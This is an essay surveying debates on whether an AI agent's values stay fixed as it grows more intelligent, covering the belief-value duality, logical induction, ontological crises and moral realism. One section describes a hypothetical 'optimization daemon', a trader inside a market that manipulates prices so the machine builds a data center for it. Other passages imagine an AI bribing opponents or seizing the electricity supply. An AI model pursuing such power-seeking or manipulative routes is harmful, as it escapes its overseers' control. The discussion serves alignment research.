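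In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski builds on work by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker and draws each event as an arrow whose horizontal part is its probability and whose vertical part is its probability times its utility. Turning all the arrows through the same angle changes the probabilities and utilities but leaves the agent's preferences the same, as long as no probability becomes negative.

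In Demski's example, a traveler can go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (utility 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). If all four combinations are equally likely, going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. After a turn of 30 degrees, the values are about 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveler still goes left. But Left World is now about 25% likely if the traveler goes left and about 69% likely if the traveler goes right, as though the choice of path were evidence about the world. When a reader asked how there could be such a correlation, Demski agreed that it was weird, but said it followed from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms.

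According to *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, an agent's probabilities are unique in Jeffrey and Bolker's framework if its utilities are unbounded, or if its judgements about which of two events is more likely count as basic data along with its preferences. (When outcomes can be good or bad without limit, any other probabilities that fit the same preferences would include a negative one.) Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, shows that an observer can often identify both beliefs and utilities when agents depart from expected utility theory. This result is little help to the engineer if her machine follows the theory perfectly.

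### Is the value missing or only hidden?

Nobody could tell the original machine from the reweighted one by watching them dig, but an engineer who opened them up might find 1/2 stored in one and 2/3 in the other. *Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that two accounts of an agent can imply the same preferences and still not be psychologically equivalent, if they assign the agent very different degrees of belief.

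So the duality alone limits only what an observer can infer from choices. Both machines have a separate utility function that digging doesn't change, so both could be value-locked. But the engineer must keep each utility function with its own starting probabilities, because the machine's choices depend on both. If she put the reweighted machine's utilities into the original machine, A would score 0.5 × 2 = 1 and B would score 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25, so the machine would dig at B.

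Some agents may have no separate utility function for the engineer to find. Demski later said that much of the point of his arrows, for him, was that an agent can have an expected value for everything without a utility function behind those values. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, by contrast, describes an agent whose utilities depend on both its beliefs and an "intrinsic utility function" over the things it ultimately cares about. The utility that agent gives to buying a quarry can fall while its intrinsic utilities stay the same, as with the paperclip machine and the alloy. If an agent has only the expected values, the engineer can't say whether a fall in one of them was a change of belief or a change of value.

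Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, asked in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009) why preferences should divide into beliefs and values. Part of the puzzle was Independence, the axiom that what you prefer in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Suppose you will get a piece of fruit after a coin toss, and you want it to be the same kind whether the coin lands heads or tails. Then you can't score the two results separately and average them, so expected utility theory doesn't describe your preferences. Dai noted that preferences can violate Independence without being circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A).

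The other part of the puzzle was why we represent preferences as a probability function and a utility function. Vladimir Nesov had pointed out that two probability functions would do equally well. One could give each event its probability, and the other its probability multiplied by its utility, suitably scaled. Dai tentatively suggested that the usual pair takes less work, because an agent with new evidence has to update only one of the two functions. He also thought evolution might have favored people who shared their starting beliefs and differed only in their values. If you and I start from the same beliefs and you trust me, I can tell you my conclusions without going through all my evidence.

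If Dai is right about the drawback, even a designer who doesn't care about locking values has a reason to build a machine whose utility function never changes.

Two of his readers disagreed about whether animals have anything like this. If someone pokes a dog with a hot poker whenever it barks, the dog stops barking. One reader said the dog wants to avoid pain, as it always did, and now believes that barking leads to pain. The other thought it more likely that the connections that lead to barking had weakened, which is neither clearly a belief nor clearly a value. The first replied that one could build an equivalent model with an explicit utility function. The other thought such a model would be too slow, since a dog decides to bark almost instantly. Even a slow model would support the claim that a mind with separable values could exist, but it wouldn't help anyone lock the actual dog's values.

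The duality is more troubling when an agent changes its probabilities without new evidence. Suppose the original machine thinks all night about the data it already has and raises its probability that the survey is right from 1/2 to 2/3. In the morning it makes the same choices as a machine that kept 1/2 but decided that paperclips count double if the survey is right. Bayes' rule determines how far new evidence moves the probabilities. To study how thinking alone could change them, Taylor uses a theory she helped develop.

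### A market in mathematical statements

A perfect Bayesian immediately knows everything that follows from what it already knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, it must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A limited agent needs a reasonable opinion about the digit before it has done the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm for forming such opinions.

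The algorithm works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Computer programs buy and sell these shares. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient program that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

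Suppose a market charges 20 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7, for digits too far out to calculate quickly. A trader who keeps selling these shares will pay out about one time in ten, and so will make an average of 10 cents a share while the price stays there. The market can only prevent this by lowering the price to about 10 cents, which matches the 10% probability that is sensible for someone who can't do the calculation.

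Gödel showed that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute, so the market can't rely on proofs to settle every price. The price of such a statement can't swing back and forth forever, because a trader could keep buying at 30 cents and selling at 70. It has to settle, but logic doesn't determine the value, and two logical inductors can settle on different prices. Taylor takes this as evidence against diagonality, because two reasoners could think forever without making any mistake that a trader could exploit, and still disagree.

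She then imagines using the market for values. Its language can include new symbols, so a designer could add one for utility. If the designer doesn't define the symbol completely, the traders will bet on statements about it, such as "a forest has more utility than a parking lot". Early prices may be crude. As trading continues, the prices come to reflect patterns and become more consistent with one another, so the agent's judgements about what is better change through thought alone. This change is oblique because thinking shifts the agent's values without forcing every such agent to adopt the same ones.

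Taylor uses the same reasoning to reinterpret Yudkowsky's story about the aliens who pay for paperclips. She points out that the story relies on the duality, since it replaces a strange desire with a strange belief. To make the belief behave more like a final value, she suggests placing the payment in the far future and perhaps in another universe. But intelligent people who believed in such a payment would keep rethinking which aliens were honest and what the aliens would count as a paperclip. If beliefs can stand in for values, she argues, we should expect values to shift in a similar way.

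A designer can respond simply by writing the value down separately. If U is defined as the number of paperclips, the market's bets are only about how many paperclips a plan would produce. Similarly, if an agent wants paperclips for their own sake, its desire doesn't rest on beliefs about aliens that it could revise. The duality shows that a belief and a value can lead to the same choices at a given moment. It doesn't show that they respond to further thought in the same way, and a designer can make sure that they don't.

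Taylor answers that a machine with a separate value would still have other parts that matter in the way values do. Suppose two machines have the same U but different markets, and they must choose between two plans. Which plan makes more paperclips depends on a statement that nobody can prove or refute, so the machines might disagree about the plans forever. By the duality, this would be just like having different values. If someone found a Bayesian version of logical induction, a designer could perhaps write down the machine's starting opinions about such statements and lock them too. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor used to work, tried for some time to find such a version and failed.

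One commenter objected that the strong form of orthogonality already makes an exception for goals that are hard to pursue, and that a goal which depends on an undecidable statement is hard in this way. It's also doubtful that undecidable statements would often affect decisions about paperclips. Taylor's argument does establish that two machines with the same locked value may act differently, even after unlimited thought, though both would still be value-locked.

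Logical induction is also an awkward model of a working agent. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, many of its good properties hold only in the very long run, and it makes no decisions, including about what to think about.

### Symmetries

Taylor next argues that thinking tends to reveal symmetries between the things people value, and that people then adjust their values to fit. For example, someone might care about being made of the same atoms tomorrow as today, then stop caring after learning that physics treats atoms of the same kind as interchangeable. Taylor finds that people who have thought more about questions like these are more likely to accept the unintuitive answers. She can't see how to describe such changes as Bayesian updates with a constant utility function.

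The pattern she describes could have other causes. People who like tidy principles may be more willing to spend years thinking about them. Noticing a symmetry also doesn't force anyone to act on it. Suppose the paperclip machine values the clips from its oldest factory at 2 and all others at 1. It can discover that the clips are physically identical and keep valuing them differently, because its utility function doesn't depend on physical differences. People usually want their values to be principled, and that desire may be why they act on the symmetries they notice. A machine could be built with the same desire, but the discovery wouldn't create it.

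### Unwanted optimizers

Taylor's argument from "optimization daemons" is about values a designer never intended. Some AI designs search through huge numbers of programs to find ones that predict well. A program that happens to be an agent with its own goal might do well in the search and then use its position to take over. She gives the example of a trader in a logical inductor that manipulates prices to bring itself into existence in the real world.

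A trader might bet correctly on 10,000 statements, become rich, and then spend its fortune buying shares in "a new data center would lead to more paperclips". This would raise the price, so the machine would believe the statement and build the data center, giving the trader a computer to run on. The trader may lose all its money when the statement turns out to be false, but by then it would no longer need the market.

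Taylor concludes that simple ways of dividing an agent into beliefs and values tend to fail at scale, and that any successful division will look quite different. She infers this from a record of failed designs, and says someone could refute her by finding a theory immune to daemons. One commenter was confident that designers could build something like an immune system against daemons.

The trader corrupts the beliefs that connect the machine's utility function to the world, but never edits the function itself, so the machine still wants paperclips while it builds what the trader wants. This is an extreme case of the trouble with proxies. It doesn't show that reasoning revises values, and an agent that loved humanity would be at risk in the same way.

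### Values in the way a person divides the world

Taylor also doubts that human brains contain a part that holds values and is unaffected by language and reflection. People can switch between describing themselves as basically selfish and basically altruistic while behaving much the same. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz uses reinforcement learning to develop a more detailed account of how human values might be spread out in this way.

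Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" If she had asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have eaten something else. In reinforcement learning, an agent's state space is the set of states and actions it divides its situation into. Aronowitz argues that Masha's old values remain in her state space and are still part of what she values.

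She considers the rival view that a state space merely reflects values that are located elsewhere. This fits an artificial agent that has to walk through hedge mazes. Its designer decides on the reward first, which is to escape quickly, and then looks for the best way to represent the maze:

value of a representation = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

A plain grid might be the best state space for this agent, while an agent that trims the hedges would need to represent their height. Anyone who knew the agent's reward, mazes and limitations could predict its state space about as well as possible, so there is no need to look for further values in it.

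Human state spaces have other sources. In one experiment that Aronowitz discusses, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French is more likely than German to use a new verb when a moving object changes direction, and the French speakers were more likely to mark a new event at those points. Some other divisions, such as indoors and outdoors, seem to be common to everyone. Masha's divisions come from her own past. Redrawing all these boundaries whenever a person's explicit values changed would take a great deal of effort, which would be wasted if the person later changed back.

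If state spaces are part of valuing, learning to describe the world differently can change a person's values. Aronowitz imagines Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but spends a lot of time with a brother who does. As they make plans together, Zaid gradually picks up his brother's way of dividing up the world. On her view, this gives him some reason to start caring about birds explicitly, because coherent values are better. On the rival view, he has only acquired an inefficient way of planning. She admits she isn't sure her verdict is intuitive.

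Zaid is close to the kind of agent the critic of locked values was looking for, one whose reasons for changing what he wants come from how he represents the world. But Aronowitz limits the argument to agents with limited computing power, and accepts that in some artificial agents the state space merely reflects the reward. The paperclip machine could be such an agent if its designer fixed its goal first and it kept checking its categories against that goal. It would be more like Masha if it had made tacks for ten years before the engineer changed its utility function. It might still sort the contents of every scrapyard into things that can and can't become tacks, and the engineer would have to decide whether that was a bad habit or a value it still held from before the change.

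### Shifting without converging

Dai questioned how much the obliqueness thesis would change in practice. If superintelligent agents can end up with different values, only some of which resemble human values, then the values people give an AI at the start seem to him as important as ever. Yudkowsky had also anticipated some complications of this kind. He proposed that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, which already allows for some change.

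Taylor disagreed. She thinks people have less influence over the far future than they would if orthogonality were true, and that whatever influence they have must pass through a translation that doesn't preserve their values exactly. She compares it to steering a boat in a current, where ignoring the current is as useless as giving up on the rudder. Dai asked whether she meant that a superintelligence might be unable to share our present values, so that we would have to choose between superintelligence and those values. She said that was close to her position. Her main argument for this is that intelligent agents change their ontologies, and that no one has found a satisfactory way to carry a goal across the change.

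## Can a goal survive a change in how the agent sees the world?

Taylor's argument about ontologies is easiest to follow with a goal that seems impossible to misunderstand. Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) asks how to build an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had vast computing power. He chose diamond because it has a crisp physical definition. According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, you can measure the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

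Suppose the engineer who builds this agent knows about atoms but not what is inside them. In the agent's model of the world, every atom is an indivisible object with a number for its type and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

The agent then discovers that atoms have nuclei, and later that nuclei and electrons are patterns in quantum fields. Its best new model contains no type-6 objects. The utility function is unchanged and still counts these objects, but the count is now zero.

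A person would say that a carbon atom has turned out to be a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and would go on making diamonds. The agent won't do this unless its design provides for it. Suppose its utility function returns 0 for any world without type-6 objects. The agent gives quantum physics a probability of 0.999999 and keeps 0.000001 for the possibility that atoms are indivisible after all, and that a giant computer made of them is feeding it false evidence. For any action a,

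EU(a) = 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × (expected diamonds if atoms are indivisible)

The first term is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent chooses all its actions for the sake of a possibility to which it gives a one-in-a-million chance. Arbital describes such an agent as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, and says it isn't obvious how the agent would behave.

This agent's value is read-only, since every update leaves V unchanged. But protecting the utility function from edits did nothing to keep the agent making diamonds.

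An agent can also run into this problem without revising its physics. A realistic agent would describe the world at several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an airplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. A utility function written for the old representation could then fail in the same way.

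### Translating the old model into the new one

Arbital calls the missing step utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem. For small artificial worlds, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already tried out a method:

1. Write each model as a finite set of hidden states. An action moves the agent between states with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain sensor readings with certain probabilities. Both models have to use the same actions and sensors.
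2. Look for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and for another map that goes from the old model to the new.
3. Score the two maps by how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, translate the starting state into the old model, work out the result there, and translate it back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatch with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.
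4. Take the maps with the smallest total mismatch and use φ to carry the utilities across.

If o is a state of the old model and s is a state of the new one, then

new U(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × old U(o)

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. Different runs ended with different maps, and the table below shows the best of ten. The last column adds a second goal that is not in de Blanc's paper.

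| New square | Old square | Utility if the agent wanted the right end | Utility if it wanted the second square from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end survives unchanged, because the sensors identify that square in both models. The other goal becomes blurred. The agent still likes square 2 best, but it now gives square 3 half the full value. If the agent translated this goal back into the four-square model, de Blanc's figures imply that the second square would be worth about 0.85 and the third about 0.14. Under the first goal, the right end would still be worth 1. Over a long series of discoveries, the blurring could add up. An agent can reduce it by keeping its original model and translating from that each time, instead of from its latest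 translation.

Sometimes several maps from an agent's old model to its new one fit equally well. Suppose the old model has two rooms, A and B, that look the same to the agent's sensors. One action takes the agent to the other room, and another leaves it where it is. The agent wants to be in A. Its new theory has no rooms, only two states of a field, X and Y, which look the same and respond to the two actions in the same way, so A could map to either X or Y.

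| Translation | Mismatch | Utility of X | Utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is A and Y is B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X is B and Y is A | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both maps are perfect, and they give the agent opposite goals. De Blanc wants the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' labels, so his method cannot choose between the maps. Treating each new state as half A and half B would score worse and leave the agent with no preference between the new states. If room A had a lamp that the sensors could detect, the method could choose one map over the other.

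De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests that a programmer could specify a family of possible models and have the utility function translated into all of them before turning the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start, but the programmer would have to anticipate the form of every theory the agent might come to believe.

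### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes a more general rule. When X turns out to consist of Y, Y should by default take over X's role in the utility function. For example, people who want the world to be warm for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might decide that there is no such thing as heat, only particles bumping into one another, and despair. Or they might conclude that heat was made of moving particles all along and is as valuable as before. Yudkowsky recommends the second response.

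Some rescues are more complicated. If these people had valued the heat of chili peppers as well as the heat of fireplaces, they would have to decide what to do when they learned that the two are physically different. Or they might have believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and come to value the fluid. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the closest real thing, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky suggests they might instead go back to the feelings about warmth they had before adopting the mistaken theory.

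People can go back in this way because they had their feelings before they formed their theories. The diamond agent has only a rule for counting type-6 objects, with no earlier feelings about diamonds to consult.

Yudkowsky offers the rescue as advice and doesn't claim that every consistent agent would take it. Someone who had given up on warmth would be just as consistent as someone who had come to value moving particles, and neither would want to become the other. The Arbital argument is meant for a confused person who hasn't settled on either view. The diamond agent isn't confused, because it assigns a utility of 0 to every quantum world. The argument would give it no reason to change, so the engineer has to build the rule in before the agent makes its discovery.

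### Concepts that a new theory has to contain

Heat is easy to rescue because modern physics still has something that behaves as heat did. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this is bound to happen. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what an agent observes. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latents. Alice wants to be sure that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his turns out to be. It has to satisfy two conditions:

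- **Mediation:** once you know the latent, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part on its own is enough to determine the latent.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. You can measure it very precisely from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, learning how particles move in one chunk gives you almost no information about how they move in a distant chunk.

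Wentworth and Lorell require that Bob's latents also satisfy mediation, so the latents have to account for everything the two chunks have in common. That includes the temperature, since each chunk reveals it, so Bob's latents must contain the temperature in some form. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his latent and trivially satisfy mediation. Alice's latent can be worked out from whichever he chooses only if each chunk on its own determines it.

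The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and does the same with another 1,000 flips. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

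De Blanc had worried about an agent trained in classical physics that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms, then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects. By the theorem, if the new theory makes the same predictions about chunks of gas and explains what the chunks have in common, it must contain temperature in some form, though the agent still has to find it. Diamond may be a similar case, since any small piece of a large, uniform crystal shows what the rest is like.

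However, the theorem doesn't cover every discovery. Some parts of the world have no natural latent, even approximately. The theorem also applies only if Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about the parts in question, but scientists often adopt a new theory because the old one predicted wrongly.

A new theory can also introduce distinctions that the old concept didn't cover. When the diamond agent learns about neutrons, it finds that some carbon nuclei have eight instead of six. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, and a faithful translation of the old concept might not determine whether a crystal of it counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees once we know that minds are made of parts, and that chimpanzees have some of the parts but not others.

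### Does science require value drift?

The writer William Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that an agent with a rigid goal couldn't get through changes like these:

1. Radical science brings on ontological crises.
2. People survive such crises because a human mind is not a single agent with one utility function. The person who gets coffee in the morning wants slightly different things from the person who wanders around campus in the evening, and people also carry models of other people's perspectives in their heads. All of these go to work on a new picture of the world. Some cope better than others, and they merge into someone whose values have shifted a little.
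3. If this is the only way to survive a crisis, any mind capable of science must be open to value drift.
4. An AI would have to do pioneering science, or understand human minds, before it could rapidly become powerful enough to be dangerous.
5. So a paperclip maximizer rigid enough to keep its goal would be too poor a scientist to be dangerous, and people could see it coming and destroy it.

Gillis admits that this is cold comfort, because an AI that had drifted to some other alien goal could still be dangerous.

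Much radical science doesn't disturb an agent's goals. The diamond agent's goal was disturbed because the engineer wrote its utility function in terms of the smallest things in its model. A machine that wants paperclips needn't change its goal when it discovers quarks if its model still includes paperclips at a higher level. Gillis's examples of pioneering science include protein folding, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict protein shapes by training against a fixed objective.

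It is also doubtful that people get through crises by letting their values drift. In the discussion of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, one reader said that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that ceasing to believe in an all-powerful God can change a person's goals a great deal. The two examples are compatible if what matters is whether the goal depended on the abandoned belief. A student can still enjoy the same paintings after learning quantum mechanics, but someone who wanted to obey God no longer believes there is anyone to obey.

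The essay's author objected that a college course doesn't make anyone orders of magnitude more intelligent. The first reader answered that if changing people's goals requires such a leap in intelligence, then the leap, rather than the new ontology, causes the change.

The argument is weakest where it moves from how people cope to how any mind must cope. Gillis states this step conditionally and doesn't show that there is no other way. De Blanc's agent is a small counterexample, since it has one utility function and no rival selves, and its goal survives the discovery of a fifth square. A more sophisticated machine could try a thousand translations of its goal in parallel and choose among them by a fixed rule. It would have many perspectives on what its goal refers to, but the ones it rejected would not affect what it pursues.

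The conclusion also holds only if a rigid agent is harmless. An agent that can't do radical science could ask a separate system that can, as Armstrong's agent does with its oracle. The oracle would have to understand what the agent meant by "paperclip", but the agent could keep its old view of the world. And an agent whose goal now refers to something bizarre, like fundamental carbon, may be as capable as before.

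*Ah Motiva 2* (2025) makes a related argument that applies to minds unlike ours. Someone who values blueberries has to be able to refer to them in a way that stays open to later discoveries. The essay also considers people who value parliamentary government. A parliament that can't understand a powerful new technology will lose control to those who can. Similarly, a value that can't be extended to new ways of thinking will lose control of the mind to other values.

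This is the danger that proxies posed for a value in a protected module, and it would arise in any mind that keeps learning. But a parliament that learns to regulate a new technology hasn't stopped being a parliament. The argument shows that a lasting value needs some way to take in new things, which is compatible with its remaining the same value. (Translation may also be a handicap in competition, if goals that lead directly to greater intelligence don't need it.)

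### Goals that don't fit the model

*Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* (2026) concludes that an agent can hold only goals that its world-model can express, so a worm can't want a job. The essay claims that this refutes the orthogonality thesis. More intelligence wouldn't remove the limit, because an agent is always smaller than its world and has to compress it, so some concepts will be too large to fit. The essay exempts "revealed goals", which an observer attributes to something because of what it reliably does. For example, an observer might say that a growing crystal has the goal of spreading, though nothing in the crystal represents that goal.

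One reader replied that the strong form of the thesis already allows for this, because the complexity of a goal's concepts is part of the difficulty of pursuing it. Bostrom and Armstrong had also made exceptions for goals too complicated for an agent to hold.

The reply is correct about orthogonality. The limit also does little to support the view that an agent will lose its goal as it grows more intelligent, because a richer model can usually express more goals. If the paperclip machine could represent paperclips when it had a hobbyist's grasp of metallurgy, it can presumably still represent them once it is a great physicist. It might still lose the concept while reorganizing its model to save space, as the simplified scrapyard model lost glass.

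### Carrying on in good faith

Another reader of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* suggested imagining that you tried, in good faith, to keep making diamonds as you became more intelligent. The reader thought you would have ontological crises along the way but could still do something like it, though you might end up doing many very different things.

A commenter on Arbital's entry thought the difficulty came from writing the goal into a fixed model of the world. If an agent has instead learned what a diamond is, it can relearn this in the same way when its understanding of physics changes. For example, an engineer could show it a drawer of stones and have it make more of whatever they are. When the agent discovers nuclei, it changes its mind about what the stones are made of and keeps making more of them. As with the sealed envelope, it is revising a belief about what its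 goal refers to.

Arbital considers having the agent ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. It warns that if the agent thinks of its programmers as made of carbon atoms and can find only quantum fields, it might have trouble finding them. The commenter's answer also applies here, since the agent could learn what a programmer is the same way it learned what a diamond is.

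An agent that learns its goal from examples can keep pursuing it through changes in its view of the world that would stop an agent with a hand-written definition. But the examples fit more than one goal. If the agent learns what a diamond is from a set of stones, those stones are hard and clear, consist almost entirely of carbon-12 and carbon-13, and may all have come out of the ground. The agent has to decide which of these features matter before it knows whether a carbon-14 crystal or a factory-made stone counts as a diamond.

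### When a translation changes the value

One way to check whether a translation has changed an agent's value is to see whether the agent still gives the same ranking to the outcomes it could compare before its discovery. A diamond agent that now counts nuclei with six protons still prefers a ton of diamond to a pound of it, so it has only learned more about what it always wanted. The agent that came to care only about fundamental carbon used to prefer having more of the crystals in front of it but is now indifferent to them. Its effective value has changed, even though its utility function is still the one the engineer wrote.

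Carbon-14 is harder, because the old agent had no way to compare crystals of different isotopes. Suppose the engineer had given the agent a rule for such cases, such as counting anything that forms the same bonds. That rule would have been part of the agent's values all along, like the exchange rate between the letters in the envelope, so the agent could work out how to treat carbon-14 without changing its values.

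Without a rule, the answer might depend on where a search started, or on which representation took the least memory. Two copies of the same agent could then come to want different things, although neither had given up anything it wanted before. This is a change of value, since the agent ends up with a preference that its original goal didn't determine. The values also shift without converging, as *The Obliqueness Thesis* predicts. The choice between X and Y is more serious, because one translation would completely reverse the other's preferences, and there may be no fact about which of them is faithful to the goal of being in room A.

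In the earlier notation, g can return V every time while reasoning changes φ, and the agent's behavior depends on both V and φ. An engineer who wants to lock a value therefore also has to lock the rule for choosing translations, including a way to break ties. She can make ties less likely by choosing a goal about something the agent can recognize in many ways, such as paperclips. The agent can also avoid some choices between translations. For example, diamonds made of carbon-12 count under any reasonable translation, and carbon-14 is so rare that the agent would lose almost nothing by leaving it out.

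## Would reflection lead an agent to reject its own goal?

The diamond agent had to work out what its goal referred to, but it never asked whether diamonds were worth making. People do ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, and sometimes give one up as a result. If a sufficiently intelligent agent would do the same, its values might change even if it could keep them intact through every scientific discovery.

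According to Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the standard argument that AI threatens human existence trades on two ideas of intelligence. They give the argument two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

They accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. The Go program AlphaGo is highly skilled in this sense, but it threatens nobody because it considers only the board. An AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider its wider context. For example, a chess computer would become dangerous if it looked beyond the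 choice of moves and realized that controlling the world's electricity supply would help it play better.

Müller and Cannon imagine a much more powerful AlphaGo that can think "I can win if I bribe my opponent" and "I can't win if someone turns me off". Defenders of orthogonality seem to assume that it can't also think "Winning by superior play is more honorable" or "Some things are more important than winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, can see that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and may let the child win. Anyone who says that a general intelligence wouldn't do the same needs to argue that it can't reflect on its goals, wouldn't bother, would never revise them, or would revise them and carry on as before.

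### Judging a goal by the goal itself

The mathematician Olle Häggström offers such an argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He says a superintelligent Go player could consider any thought a person can, but it wouldn't accept them all, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese without believing it. The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, because the number of wins is one of the things being held equal. If the term means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree with the claim and still go on with its plan, because it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments.

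This makes the distinction between the thoughts less arbitrary. The machine thinks about its power supply because it would lose games without power. It can also think about honor, and will if its opponents care about it. But learning that one way of winning is more honorable gives it no reason to prefer that way.

Müller and Cannon illustrate their distinction with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, and a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general in their example never asks whether the war is worth winning. She revises every goal except winning the war, which she uses to decide which battles matter, so an agent could be as flexible as she is and still have a locked final value.

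Häggström's paperclip maximizer kept its goal because it compared paperclips with ecosystems by which choice would lead to more paperclips. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognize that ecosystems are worth more by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier.

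He later admits that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. It would also let him redescribe any machine that gave up its goal as having wanted something else all along. His answer works better as a point about design. An engineer can build a machine that looks for worthier goals or one that doesn't, and only the first has a built-in reason to replace its goal when it finds one. (Häggström does allow for special cases, as when a stronger agent threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changes its goal.)

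### Discovering what is worth pursuing

Lindenfors's deeper measure might exist even if nobody built it into the machine. Moral realists believe there are facts about what is good or worth pursuing that don't depend on what anyone wants. A realist can argue that a machine far more intelligent than any person would discover that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal. Our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer does little to rebut this argument. We can also imagine someone who is brilliant about everything except evolution, which he rejects, but we would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

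The realist's argument needs three premises:

- **Realism:** there are facts about what is worth pursuing, whatever anyone happens to want.
- **Discovery:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- **Motivation:** any such agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls the combination of moral realism, discovery and motivation the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it. Suppose a fairly confident realist gives realism a probability of 0.8, the agent's discovery of the moral truth 0.7 if realism is true, and its motivation to act on that truth 0.5 if both hold. She should then give the combination a probability of only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28.

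Bostrom replies that an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override its other motives. This reply is compatible with realism about value, since a machine could go on making paperclips even if it were a fact that they are worthless.

The reply doesn't affect discovery either, and a realist will doubt Bostrom's other suggestion, that a brilliant planner might be unable to grasp moral facts. If a superintelligence can learn calculus and reason well about abstract subjects in general, it should be able to reason well about ethics too. But a mistake in calculus can make the factories it builds collapse, while a mistake about whether paperclips are worth making won't stop it from making them. It may not find a contradiction in its beliefs either, because a mistaken view of what matters can be consistent. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays knows how much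 the pain will hurt, that he will be the one to feel it, and that the names of the days are a convention. If he is making a mistake, more knowledge of this kind won't reveal it to him.

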